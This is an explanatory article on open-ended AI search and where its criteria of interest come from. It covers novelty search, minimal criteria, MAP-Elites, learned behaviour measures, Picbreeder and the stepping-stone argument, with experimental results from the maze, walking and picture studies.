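# Open-ended discovery by AI and where its sense of what is interesting comes from

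## What open-ended search is and why it needs a way to choose

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things without settling on a final result. Natural evolution is the standard example. Life on Earth began with something like a single bacterial cell, and several billion years later that cell's descendants include oak trees, birds and people. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) describe this history as a single run of one algorithm, which produced all of nature and shows no sign of finishing. Human technology and culture are the other usual example. Inventions spread from one person to others, who build on them, and nobody decides in advance where this will lead.

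AI researchers want to write software with this property. Such software might produce building designs, music, theorems or new tasks for its own training. The field calls any such product an artifact. In 2017, Stanley and colleagues wrote that no algorithm had even a hint of evolution's inventiveness. The Japanese research company Sakana AI (2026) still lists self-directed, open-ended curiosity among the things that biological intelligence has and current AI lacks.

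Open-ended search has no goal to measure its results against, so it needs another rule for deciding what to keep. That rule has been hard to find, and researchers disagree about where it should come from.

### Searching with a goal and without one

Most computer searches start from a goal. For example, if an engineer wants a robot that walks fast, the program scores each candidate gait by speed, and the search ends when a gait is fast enough or the engineer gives up.

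The goal can be very ambitious. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, gives two examples from mathematics. An internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and Anthropic's model Claude took eleven days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In both cases, people had already chosen the question and the terms in which to answer it. Mathematicians also decide which questions to ask and which definitions to write down, and Gangloff thinks models do not yet explore this way. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes open-ended discovery from optimization over a task that someone has defined beforehand.

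A search with a fixed goal keeps only the stepping stones that look like progress toward that goal at the time. A stepping stone is an artifact that makes a later, more valuable one reachable, often without resembling it. Stanley and colleagues imagine a search that rewards creatures for walking fast. If a precursor to wings appeared, the search would discard it because it does nothing for walking speed.

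Evolution also kept creating new problems to solve. Trees were one solution to the problem of surviving and reproducing, and once they existed, a long-necked animal like the giraffe could live by eating their leaves. Stanley and colleagues conclude from this example that a fully open-ended system has to produce new problems as well as new solutions.

### The methods involved

The oldest method in the field is the evolutionary algorithm. The program starts with a population of candidates, usually random ones (Corne and Lones, 2018, *Evolutionary Algorithms*). For the walking robot, each candidate might be a list of numbers that control the legs. The program then makes changed copies. Mutation alters individual numbers at random, commonly with a 4 to 8% chance for each, and recombination mixes the numbers of two parents. Next the program scores every candidate on its performance, called its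 fitness, and selection removes those with the lowest scores. The survivors become the parents of the next generation, and the cycle repeats.

Open-ended versions often add an archive of earlier artifacts, which the program uses to judge new ones by comparison or to build them. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), which describes one such system, likens the archive to the scientific literature. A researcher reads a small part of the literature, has an idea, checks whether anyone has had it before, and publishes it if it is new and interesting. Others can then build on it.

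Every version of this cycle has a selection criterion, the rule the system uses to choose which artifacts to keep, build on or explore next. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm selects by fitness score. Without a goal, there is no fitness score, but the program still has to choose which candidates become parents.

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a single learner, called an agent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it as a loop. The agent observes its situation and selects an action, the environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the action was. Over many rounds, the agent learns to collect more reward. Programmers have trained agents to play backgammon and fly helicopters this way. But the reward presupposes a task, which a person picks in the classic applications. An open-ended learner would have to pick its own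 tasks repeatedly, so the artifacts to be selected are often the tasks.

The newest ingredient is the foundation model, a model that learns from broad data and that developers can then adapt to a wide range of uses. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Language models are the familiar kind, and they learn mostly from human writing. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, point out that a foundation model can do both halves of the evolutionary cycle, writing variations on an existing artifact and judging which ones deserve further work. The 2021 paper warned that every system adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects. A defect in a model's sense of what is interesting would presumably spread in the same way to each search that uses the model as a judge.

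### A short history

The field began in artificial life, a discipline that studies living systems by trying to build them in software, hardware or chemistry. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers in the discipline were using the phrase "open-ended evolution" by the 1990s, and that a list of its grand challenges in 2000 included the question of what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life. Researchers usually built a virtual world with the features of nature they thought mattered, filled it with small programs or simulated creatures that could reproduce, and watched how long new forms kept appearing.

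*Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that two of the best-known simulated worlds, Tierra and Avida, produced a rich variety of organisms at first and then petered out. Earth's biosphere, by contrast, has gone on producing new forms for about four billion years. A third world, Geb, met the highest standard of the activity statistics, a set of measurements that the philosopher Mark Bedau introduced and that were meant to show how open-ended a system is. Yet Stanley and colleagues report that anyone watching these worlds could see how far they fell short of nature. Creatures learned to chase one another or to grow faster, and little else of interest happened.

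So the researchers had to ask what they were trying to measure. Soros and colleagues collect some of the proposed definitions. One requires that complexity can increase indefinitely, another that components keep evolving new forms instead of stopping at a stable optimum. In 2015, Emily Dolson and two co-workers instead listed signs that a system is *not* open-ended, such as a population that has stopped changing or a lack of novelty. Hughes and colleagues later proposed a formal definition based on what an observer can learn to predict. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that there is still no full consensus.

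Around 2008 the subject spread to evolutionary computation, a field that uses evolutionary algorithms to solve engineering problems. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search, an algorithm that rewards candidates for differing from earlier ones and does not need an artificial world. The broader term "open-endedness" became more common as people applied the idea to processes other than biological evolution. Researchers also began to study human culture in its own right. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) calls culture a welcome second example of an open-ended system, because the field had been drawing all its inspiration from genetic evolution.

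Systems such as POET (2019) brought reinforcement learning into open-ended search. POET generates obstacle courses alongside the agents that learn to cross them. Later systems used foundation models, including *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which uses a language model to pick out the tasks that people would find interesting for an agent to learn.

Mathematics has an older, parallel history. Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM searched for new mathematical concepts using heuristics for interestingness that Lenat wrote by hand. Gangloff traces this work from AM through later conjecture-making programs to the systems of 2026, most of which still rely on a single criterion.

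### Why something has to choose

Producing new things is easy. For example, there are about 10<sup>120</sup> ways to colour the squares of a 20 by 20 grid black or white. A computer that had examined a billion of these pictures every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10<sup>27</sup>. A program that draws them at random will therefore hardly ever repeat itself, but nearly every picture will look like static on an old television, and people will rarely find one interesting.

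An open-ended search still needs a way to choose among its results after the errors are filtered out. An early procedure in automated reasoning, nicknamed the "British Museum algorithm", starts from the axioms and lists every possible derivation one after another. Everything on the list is true, but Gangloff remarks that it contains almost nothing anyone would call mathematics, because mathematicians want a small framework of concepts and results from which they can rebuild the rest, and being true is not enough for a statement to be included.

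Requiring the artifacts to suit the learner doesn't help much either. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to rearrange silverware. Each new arrangement is slightly different from the last and within the agent's ability, so a rule that favours learnable tasks could keep the agent rearranging silverware forever.

They built a small version of this trap in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. To 15 tasks they considered interesting, they added 90 boring ones, which were numerical repeats such as "collect N wood" with N from 2 to 10, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. An agent choosing uniformly among these 1,128 tasks would spend about 1.3% of its attempts on the interesting ones. They chose that proportion themselves, so it does not measure how rare interesting tasks are in general. But a task generator in an open-ended world could keep producing repeats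 with N above 10.

Each attempt also takes time. An agent needs many rounds of practice to master a task, and a mathematician needs time to read a proof. Gangloff observes that AI agents already produce conjectures and research ideas faster than anyone can read them, and concludes that selection becomes the bottleneck as generation gets easier. Faster computers raise the limit but don't remove it, because they also speed up generation. If a designer doesn't choose a criterion, selection is left to chance, which produces the static and the silverware.

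Researchers have proposed several better rules:

- **Novelty:** keep whatever differs most from what the system has produced before.
- **Human choice:** show the artifacts to people and build on the ones they pick.
- **Solvable difficulty:** keep the tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current learners.
- **Learning progress:** practise the tasks on which the learner's performance is changing fastest or, in a related version, seek out data that let the learner shorten its description of what it has seen.
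- **The verdict of a language model:** ask a model that has learned from human writing which artifacts people would find interesting.

### Three questions to keep apart

Disputes about these rules tend to mix up questions that can have different answers.

Human judgment about what is interesting can enter a search when someone writes the criterion, or each time the system applies it. A person who picks favourites from a screen of pictures makes a new judgment at every step. A programmer might instead decide at the start that two robots differ if they end up in different places, and the program can then apply that rule repeatedly without human help. Some theorists prefer to define interest in terms of what the agent can do. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) counts something as interesting if it expands the range of things the agent can compose from its basic parts.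 People proposed that standard, but it does not refer to human preferences once the agent is running.

Natural evolution ran for billions of years without anyone to judge what was interesting, which suggests that a search can continue without such a judgment. Organisms that failed to reproduce left no descendants, but that was a pass-or-fail condition (a "minimal criterion"), not a judgment of worth. Tierra and Avida also had self-copying organisms, yet they eventually stopped producing novelty, so reproduction and survival were not enough in those worlds. What else the biosphere has that they lacked is an open question.

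The value of a result depends on the setting and on who is judging it. Stanley and colleagues point out that bicycle gears are an innovation only where there are hills and someone who wants to climb them. Similarly, a pure mathematician may prize a theorem for its place in the theory, while a physicist wants to know what it can be used to calculate. Hughes and colleagues account for this by defining open-endedness relative to an observer. Their definition allows any observer, so that evolution can qualify as open-ended, but they give human observers priority in AI research because its purpose is to make things of value to people.

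Keeping these questions separate helps prevent faulty inferences. A language model learned its sense of what is interesting from people, but a search guided by the model won't necessarily need people to keep it going. Evolution had no human judge, which is good evidence that a process can be endlessly inventive on its own. But a machine that worked this way might fill its archive with things nobody wants.

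## Novelty as the criterion

Lehman and Stanley designed novelty search to take open-ended search beyond artificial worlds. They also argued that it could solve problems that a program fails to solve when it aims directly at the solution. Most of the experiments test this second claim, because solved problems are easy to count.

### How a goal can mislead a search

An engineer might want a robot that can drive through a maze, and score each candidate by how close to the exit it stops. If the exit is just behind the end wall of a cul-de-sac, a robot that drives into the cul-de-sac gets a very good score. The route to the exit begins by leading away from it, so a robot that manages only the first few turns gets a poor score. Selection removes that robot and keeps copying the ones in the cul-de-sac. Nearly every small change to their steering makes the score worse, so the search stays there.

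Researchers call a problem like this deceptive. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* applies the term to any problem where the search must pass through worse intermediate steps to reach the best solution. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) use a practical definition, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm guided by a score for progress toward the goal won't reach it in a reasonable time. Their everyday example is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull them apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards.

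Engineers can reduce deception by keeping the population varied or by setting a series of easier goals. Lehman and Stanley object that a varied population is still selected by the same misleading score, and that a series of easier goals works only if someone already knows the steps that lead to the final goal. They also expect ambitious goals to be the most deceptive, because scores that reward the early steps towards them are harder to write.

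### How novelty search works

Novelty search keeps the evolutionary cycle of copying, mutation and selection, and replaces the fitness score with a measure of difference. Each generation goes through four steps:

1. The program runs every candidate and records what it did as a list of numbers. The features on that list are the behaviour measure. For a maze robot, they can be just the two coordinates of the place where it stops.
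2. It compares each candidate with the rest of the population and with the archive, finds the *k* most similar behaviours, and averages the distances to them. The average is the candidate's novelty.
3. The candidates with the highest novelty become the parents of the next generation.
4. Some candidates enter the archive, so that the program will compare later ones with them too.

As a formula, the novelty ρ of a candidate *x* is

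ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ<sub>1</sub>) + dist(*x*, μ<sub>2</sub>) + … + dist(*x*, μ<sub>*k*</sub>)]

where μ<sub>1</sub> is the nearest neighbour, μ<sub>2</sub> the next nearest, and so on. Lehman and Stanley, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, the 2008 paper, set *k* to 15 and used ordinary straight-line distance. (In 2011 they squared it.)

A small example with *k* = 3 shows the effect. Suppose the exit is at (10, 10), and five earlier robots stopped at (8, 8), (8, 9) and (9, 8), all in the cul-de-sac, and at (0, 0) and (3, 0), near the start. Now two new robots finish their runs:

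- **Robot A** stops at (9, 9), in the cul-de-sac. Its three nearest neighbours are 1, 1 and 1.41 away, so its novelty is 3.41 / 3 = 1.14.
- **Robot B** stops at (3, 4), in a passage that no earlier robot had entered. Its three nearest neighbours are 4, 5 and 6.40 away, so its novelty is 15.40 / 3 = 5.13.

Novelty search ranks B above A, even though B is 9.22 from the exit and A is only 1.41 away, while a search that rewards closeness to the exit would rank A higher. If B then enters the archive, a robot that stops next to it at (3, 5) scores 3.94, down from 5.55. As more robots stop in that passage, the scores there keep falling, and the search moves on to other places.

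In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) distinguish novelty from an objective in the usual sense, which describes a region the search should head for. Novelty favours no region permanently, because the score of any place depends on where the search has already been. This is their reply to the objection that novelty is just another objective.

The archive is meant to give the search a memory, so that the population doesn't wander back and forth between the same few places. But Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022) argue in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* that an archive can make it easier to go back, and that it helps mainly by correcting biases in exploration, some of which come from a poor behaviour measure. In experiments on six mazes, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) report in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*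 that an archive of randomly chosen candidates gave better results than one of the most novel candidates.

### The maze and walking experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on a simulated robot with six distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the exit. A small neural network steered the robot, and they evolved it with NEAT, a method that starts with simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They made 40 runs with each selection rule on each of two mazes and changed nothing else. A run ended when a robot stopped within five units of the exit, or after 250,000 evaluations. In a third condition, the program assigned scores at random, to check that novelty search was doing more than searching randomly.

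| Selection rule | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | not reported | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, where the robot has to move well away from the exit before it can get closer, scoring robots against the goal worked no better than giving them random scores. When novelty search succeeded, it needed 35,109 evaluations on average.

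Walking is a harder problem. Lehman and Stanley simulated a pair of legs with six joint movements to control and no information except whether each foot was touching the ground. The goal-driven search rewarded the distance covered in 15 seconds. Novelty search compared the robots' positions second by second, so it rewarded falling over in a new way as much as walking well. Over 50 runs each, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 for goal-driven search. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. More than 40% of the goal-driven runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, presumably because lunging forward and falling gets a robot farther than a clumsy first attempt at walking.

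Both tests used problems where deception was likely, and the mazes were designed to be deceptive. For a broader sample, Lehman and Stanley generated 360 mazes at random and ran each method ten times on every maze, evolving short programs instead of networks. Novelty search solved significantly more of them. But its success rate fell as the mazes got longer, and no method reliably solved many of those whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps. Novelty search isn't guided toward the exit, so in a large maze it may spend its time elsewhere.

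If there is a goal, it also helps to give it some weight. Gomes and colleagues compared pure novelty search with several methods that also took the goal into account. One of the two best gave novelty and closeness to the exit equal weight, and the other treated them as separate objectives. Both solved the mazes significantly more often than either score did alone. Lehman and Stanley warn against taking their own results as proof that novelty search is the better method. Those results do show that scoring progress can hinder a search, and that selecting for difference alone can lead to things someone wanted.

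### Vast spaces and trivial differences

Lehman and Stanley argued in 2008 that novelty search need not wander forever, because the setting limits how many ways there are to be different. Countless networks can steer a robot, but it always stops somewhere inside the walls, and robots that stop in the same place count as behaving the same.

They later tested this answer by removing two outer walls of the hard maze, so that a robot could drive out into unlimited empty space. In 100 runs, novelty search solved the open maze five times and goal-driven search twice, which is not a significant difference. A robot inside closed walls usually has to get better at steering to reach a new place, while a robot outside them only has to drive off at a slightly new angle.

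Lengthening the behaviour measure harmed novelty search much less than opening the maze did. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, which gave them 400 numbers to compare instead of two, and novelty search still solved the closed maze without a significant loss of performance. They attribute this to NEAT, whose early networks are too simple to produce chaotic, meandering paths. Gomes and colleagues later got equally good results with fixed-size networks, so novelty search does not generally depend on growing networks. However, they compared robots only by end point, so they did not test the 400-number version. Novelty search failed in the open maze with only two numbers per robot, so its success seems to depend on how easily a candidate can be different without learning anything.

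Walls make the search efficient but not open-ended. A position is a pair of decimal numbers, so a robot can always stop slightly away from every earlier stopping place. Its novelty is then tiny but above zero, which can be enough because selection depends only on which scores are highest at the time. In the 2008 version, the program also lowers the archive's entry threshold by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations pass without a new entry. As real discoveries run out, smaller and smaller differences qualify as new.

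One could count every new stopping place as a new task mastered, and in that sense the search never ends, but Lehman and Stanley concede that the result is "underwhelming" to a human observer. The theoretical analysis *Novelty search* argues that in the long run the algorithm behaves like a uniform random search. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) suspect that even after the search has reached every area, it still usefully favours candidates that tend to produce varied offspring. Even so, if a fixed list of features describes a bounded space, the search spreads across it and then fills in the gaps, and if the space is unbounded, the search can drift through it forever.

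### Adding a minimal criterion

Lehman and Stanley's own remedy, minimal criteria novelty search, borrows evolution's pass-or-fail condition. In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction*, they describe natural evolution as a process that finds many ways of surviving and reproducing. In their algorithm, a candidate must pass a test to be eligible as a parent, and the algorithm selects among those that pass based on novelty.

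In the open maze, for instance, the test could require the robot to stop inside the original outline. A robot that drove off into the open space would then score nothing, and the search would again have to produce robots that can navigate the corridors. At least one candidate has to pass, however, because if the whole first generation fails, the program has no basis for selecting one candidate over another.

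Somebody also has to set the test. Gomes and colleagues tried setting it automatically, by requiring each candidate to get at least as close to the exit as the median of its generation. This helped in the less deceptive mazes but did worse than novelty alone in the most deceptive ones. That makes sense, because a robot that has just started on the right route may well be farther from the exit than the median, and the test then excludes it. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) evolves the mazes together with the robots, and needs neither a behaviour measure nor an archive.

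A minimal criterion rules out whole regions of worthless novelty, but it does not filter out trivial differences among the candidates that pass. For example, two robots that stop a millimetre apart inside the maze are both eligible.

### Quality diversity: the best of each kind

Quality diversity algorithms look for a large collection of candidates that differ from one another and are also good at something. Making the whole population compete together would work against that goal. Lehman and Stanley compared it to making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers on speed. In 2011 they therefore added local competition to novelty search, so that a candidate's performance is judged only against the 15 candidates most like it.

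*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a simpler and very widely used method called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. The program divides the range of each feature into intervals, which produces a grid with one cell for every combination. It places some random robots in the grid, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the robot there, and measures the copy's height, weight and speed. If the cell for that height and weight is empty, the program puts the copy there. If the cell already holds a robot, the program keeps the faster of the two. The result is a map of the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight.

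This deals directly with trivial differences. Two robots that differ only slightly in height usually fall into the same cell, and only the faster one survives. Slow robots with unusual builds also survive, and they can turn out to be stepping stones.

Mouret and Clune tested the method on small neural networks that had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. Their map had 512 by 512 cells, arranged by how much wiring a network used and how cleanly it divided into modules. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more of the map and found better networks than novelty search with local competition, random sampling or an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. It also beat the ordinary algorithm at finding the single best network, which was that algorithm's only objective. They traced the ancestry of four final networks and found that the lineages often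 crossed distant parts of the map. They called these results preliminary, but the method caught on. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from the French computing laboratory LORIA, lists among its uses the search for prompts that make Meta's Llama 3 misbehave and AlphaEvolve, Google's system for making mathematical discoveries.

The number of cells in the grid grows exponentially with the number of features. With ten intervals per feature, two features make 100 cells and ten make ten billion. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, avoid this growth by dividing the space differently. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes a more recent variant, Dominated Novelty Search, that needs no boundaries set in advance.

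A more basic difficulty for open-ended search is that a grid has a finite number of cells, and once they are full the program can only replace the robots in them with better ones. A robot that is remarkable for something other than its height, weight or speed gets no credit for it. The "quality" half of the method also brings back a performance score, which open-ended search was supposed to do without.

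### Who decides which differences count

In all of these methods except the coevolving mazes, the program compares only the features on its list. In the maze experiments, the list held only the robot's final position, which Lehman and Stanley explain they chose because reaching a certain place was what mattered. The program had no information about where the exit was, but their choice meant that it judged novelty by where the robot ended up and ignored the route.

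They also measured how much this choice matters. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, robots in different parts of the maze counted as identical if they were equally far away, and successful runs fell from 39 to 11 out of 40. When they instead recorded each position only as a square on a four-by-four grid, the program still solved the hard maze but took about three times as long. A crude measure can therefore work well if it preserves the right distinctions, but to choose them a researcher needs some idea of what the search ought to find.

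Sometimes the features on the list are just the ones a researcher is curious about. Clune and others had evolved soft-bodied virtual robots from four materials, one of them stiff like bone, which the winning designs hardly ever used. A direct reward for using bone might have produced too much of it. With MAP-Elites, Mouret and Clune could instead make the proportion of bone one of the features, and the program would look for the best robot at each proportion.

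Human judgment enters novelty search through the choice of behaviour measure. This choice is easy for a robot in a maze, but for a theorem or a piece of music, deciding which differences matter is most of the problem. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), a review, notes that the choice determines the shape of the whole collection and often takes expertise. Researchers still routinely make it in advance, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) defines the standard problem with the behaviour measure as a given.

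### Learning the behaviour measure

Several groups have tried to get the behaviour measure from data instead of writing it by hand. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, Grillotti and Cully (2021) let a robot record raw sensory data as it acts. A program learns to compress each recording into a few numbers, which the search uses as the behaviour measure. Their system, AURORA, performed about as well as versions with hand-written measures, and its behaviours were novel in more respects. *AutoQD* (2025) calls hand-written measures a fundamental limitation of the field, and also found varied and capable behaviours without them.

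With these methods, people don't have to name the important features, but they still choose the sensors and what to record. The compression method then determines which information is kept. A program that compresses video of a robot will tend to keep whatever varies most, which could include a lamp flickering in the background.

For text and code, the learned measure often comes from human material. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) compares a language model's outputs partly by their meaning, using a language model that turns sentences into numbers. For code, it adds hand-picked features, including the number of lines and whether a program is iterative, recursive, functional or library-based. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which is about discovering new sounds, warns that hand-written measures can miss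 important relationships and that classifiers trained on labelled examples can inherit their biases.

Another approach is to use many measures. The robot system in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) samples a range of performance scores and behaviour measures, so no expert has to design the right combination. One bad choice is then less likely to ruin the search, but the sampling method still determines which measures the system can try.

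Automatic measures do better on some tests than on others. AURORA matched hand-written measures at building a varied collection of capable robots. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) tested whether learned measures agree with people about which behaviours are different, and found that measures learned from data alone did much worse than one trained on human answers. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) also found that a measure trained on human feedback outperformed the fully automatic ones, and that it compared well with measures experts had written by hand.

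## People as the judges of what is interesting

Another way to bring in human judgment is interactive evolution, in which people look at the artifacts and pick the ones they want more of. The biologist Richard Dawkins demonstrated it in 1986 with Biomorphs, a program that displayed simple patterns and bred new ones from whichever the user chose. The method suits pictures and music, which people judge easily but can't easily score with a formula.

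The weakness of using people as judges is that they get tired. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports that a typical session lasts 10 to 20 generations, which may be too few to reach anything notable. Pooling votes doesn't help much. Visitors to the Living Image Project's website voted on each generation of pictures, and it took 14 months and 8,346 votes to complete 25 generations. Visitors also had no way to coordinate their choices, so the pictures rarely moved toward a recognisable form.

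### How Picbreeder works

Secretan and colleagues took a different approach with Picbreeder, a website they opened in August 2007. A small neural network draws each picture on the site, one point at a time. The network takes the point's *x* and *y* coordinates and its distance from the centre. It returns the point's brightness, plus its colour if the picture is in colour.

The neurons apply simple functions, such as a sine wave or a bell-shaped curve. The bell-shaped curve e<sup>−*x*²</sup>, for example, is about 0.78 at both *x* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5. If the network uses *x* only through that neuron, the left half of the picture mirrors the right half, and any neuron added later can produce an eye on both sides.

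A visitor sees 15 pictures and picks one or more. The program mutates the networks that generate the chosen pictures, recombines them if the visitor picked several, and shows the next 15. The first networks have a single hidden neuron and five connections, and NEAT, the method from the maze experiments, gradually adds more. Visitors can publish a picture they like, and anyone else can continue breeding from it, which the site calls branching. The original stays in the collection, so people with different tastes can develop the same picture differently.

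By August 2010 Picbreeder had over 7,500 published pictures, 88% of them branched from earlier ones. The average picture was the product of 151 generations, although the average session lasted only 20. After seven years the site had almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users, according to Stanley in *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

The designers' judgment also influenced the pictures, since they chose functions that produce the symmetry and repetition common in nature. But the functions alone don't explain the results. When Secretan and colleagues evolved networks with random selection for similar numbers of generations, the pictures had some structure but resembled nothing familiar.

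One of the best-known pictures, the Skull, took 74 generations, so the people who bred it saw roughly 1,100 pictures. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Stanley found another well-known picture, the Car, by branching from an alien face. According to *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* (Woolley, 2012), Stanley wanted more alien faces, but the eyes moved down the picture until they looked like wheels.

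### Evolving the same pictures on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when a program deliberately searches for such pictures. They took six pictures from the site as targets and made 20 runs for each, with the same algorithm and kind of network. The program now selected candidates by how closely they matched the target. They also raised the population from 15 to 150 and allowed 30,000 generations, so a single run could examine 4.5 million pictures.

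The score compares the two pictures on the brightness of each point in a 128 by 128 grid and on the change in brightness between neighbouring points. If a feature has the value *c* in the candidate and *t* in the target, the mismatch is

*d* = 1 − e<sup>−5|*c* − *t*|</sup>

The program averages the mismatches to get the error, and the fitness is 1 − error². A run succeeded if its fitness passed 0.75.

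| Target | Runs that succeeded | Average generations (on Picbreeder) | Average connections (on Picbreeder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 of 20 | 3,774 (1) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 of 20 | 3,500 (12) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 of 20 | 4,840 (12) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 of 20 | – (5) | – (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 of 20 | – (90) | – (75) |
| Skull | 0 of 20 | – (74) | – (57) |

The score worked reasonably well. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right wiring for the Simple picture and had the program find only the connection strengths, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They blame the target rather than the score, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and a more accurate comparison would have penalised them even more.

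They also argue that rewarding resemblance leads the program to patch the picture piece by piece, which would explain the oversized networks. But on Picbreeder the number of connections correlates strongly with the number of generations (0.97), so some of the extra size may come from running for thousands of generations. The Simple picture dates from the first generation, when every network is small, so human taste can't explain its compactness. And in the ten failed Skull runs that Woolley and Stanley illustrate, the networks were undersized, with 22 to 29 connections, about half as many as the original.

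A bigger difficulty is that Woolley and Stanley chose as targets pictures that people had already found. Reproducing a particular picture is hard for anyone, and they say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the Skull again from scratch. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people search better than the program. They answer that Picbreeder's real achievement was to produce interesting pictures regularly, whichever pictures those were. Testing that would require counting the interesting pictures a program finds without a target, which they did not do.

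Later work also shows that the targets can be reached. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reports that evolution toward a single target fails on Picbreeder images, but that adding quality diversity helps. It also reports that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, works well if the network's wiring is set in advance. The failure in 2011 came from combining a target with one particular kind of search.

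### Human choice and novelty search in a maze

People can also work together with an algorithm. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, returned to the medium and hard mazes from the novelty search experiments. Their program shows the user 12 robots, each drawn as the trail it left in the maze. The user selects the promising ones and presses one of three buttons:

- **Step** breeds the next generation directly from the selected robots.
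- **Novelty** runs novelty search from those robots in the background until it has found enough new behaviours to fill the screen.
- **Optimize** evolves them toward the exit.

Six people who were familiar with evolutionary algorithms solved each maze five times. For comparison, five other people did the same task without the Novelty button, and three automatic searches ran 30 times on each maze. One of these searches rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the correct route, so the cul-de-sacs no longer misled it.

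| Method | Medium maze, average evaluations | Hard maze, average evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| People with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| People without novelty search | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Waypoints | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Closeness to the exit | 55,066 | solved in only 4 of 30 runs |

On the hard maze, people with all three buttons made an average of 32 choices and finished in under seven minutes. They pressed Novelty 59% of the time. Without that button, people needed about 1,180 choices and generally couldn't finish in one sitting.

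The users could see the whole maze, but that can't fully explain the result, because the people without the Novelty button could see it too, and the waypoints gave an automatic search the correct route. Woolley and Stanley think people also notice subtler signs, such as a robot making needless loops, that would be hard to write into a score.

But everyone in the experiment knew where the exit was and was trying to reach it. The results are good evidence that human judgment, at least that of specialists, can speed up a search for a known goal. They are weaker evidence about what happens when people follow their interest without a goal, as Picbreeder's visitors often did.

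### The stepping-stone argument

Stanley and Lehman built a general argument on Picbreeder and novelty search in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. It goes roughly like this:

1. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal usually don't resemble the goal, so measuring how close you are to it will mislead you.
2. People can sense that something has potential without knowing what it will lead to.
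3. A search for great things should therefore follow what people find interesting and keep many stepping stones, without fixing a destination.

They make an exception for modest goals. If the goal is only one stepping stone away, aiming for it makes sense.

The book gives examples of stepping stones that did not resemble what they led to, including vacuum tubes, which nobody invented with computers in mind, and radar equipment, which led to the microwave oven. The Skull's early ancestors did not resemble it either. However, its lineage included a face with eyes and a mouth before the skull appeared, so resemblance might have been a useful guide near the end.

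Some ambitious goals can also be reached by pursuing them directly, as when OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Stanley and Lehman could reply that the mathematics behind such a result came largely from people with other aims. That is a reasonable defence, but it narrows their premise to a claim about where the ideas behind a result come from. It also leaves the practical problem that it is often hard to tell in advance whether a goal is one step away or twenty.

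Picbreeder's statistics offer a partial test of whether people can recognize pictures that will lead to other good ones. Top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for all pictures. An average of 1.09 users branched each top-rated picture, compared with 0.27 for all pictures. Both figures are about four times higher for top-rated pictures, so these pictures may have had more top-rated children because more people worked on them, not because people could spot a promising parent. Most top-rated pictures also came from parents that were not top-rated.

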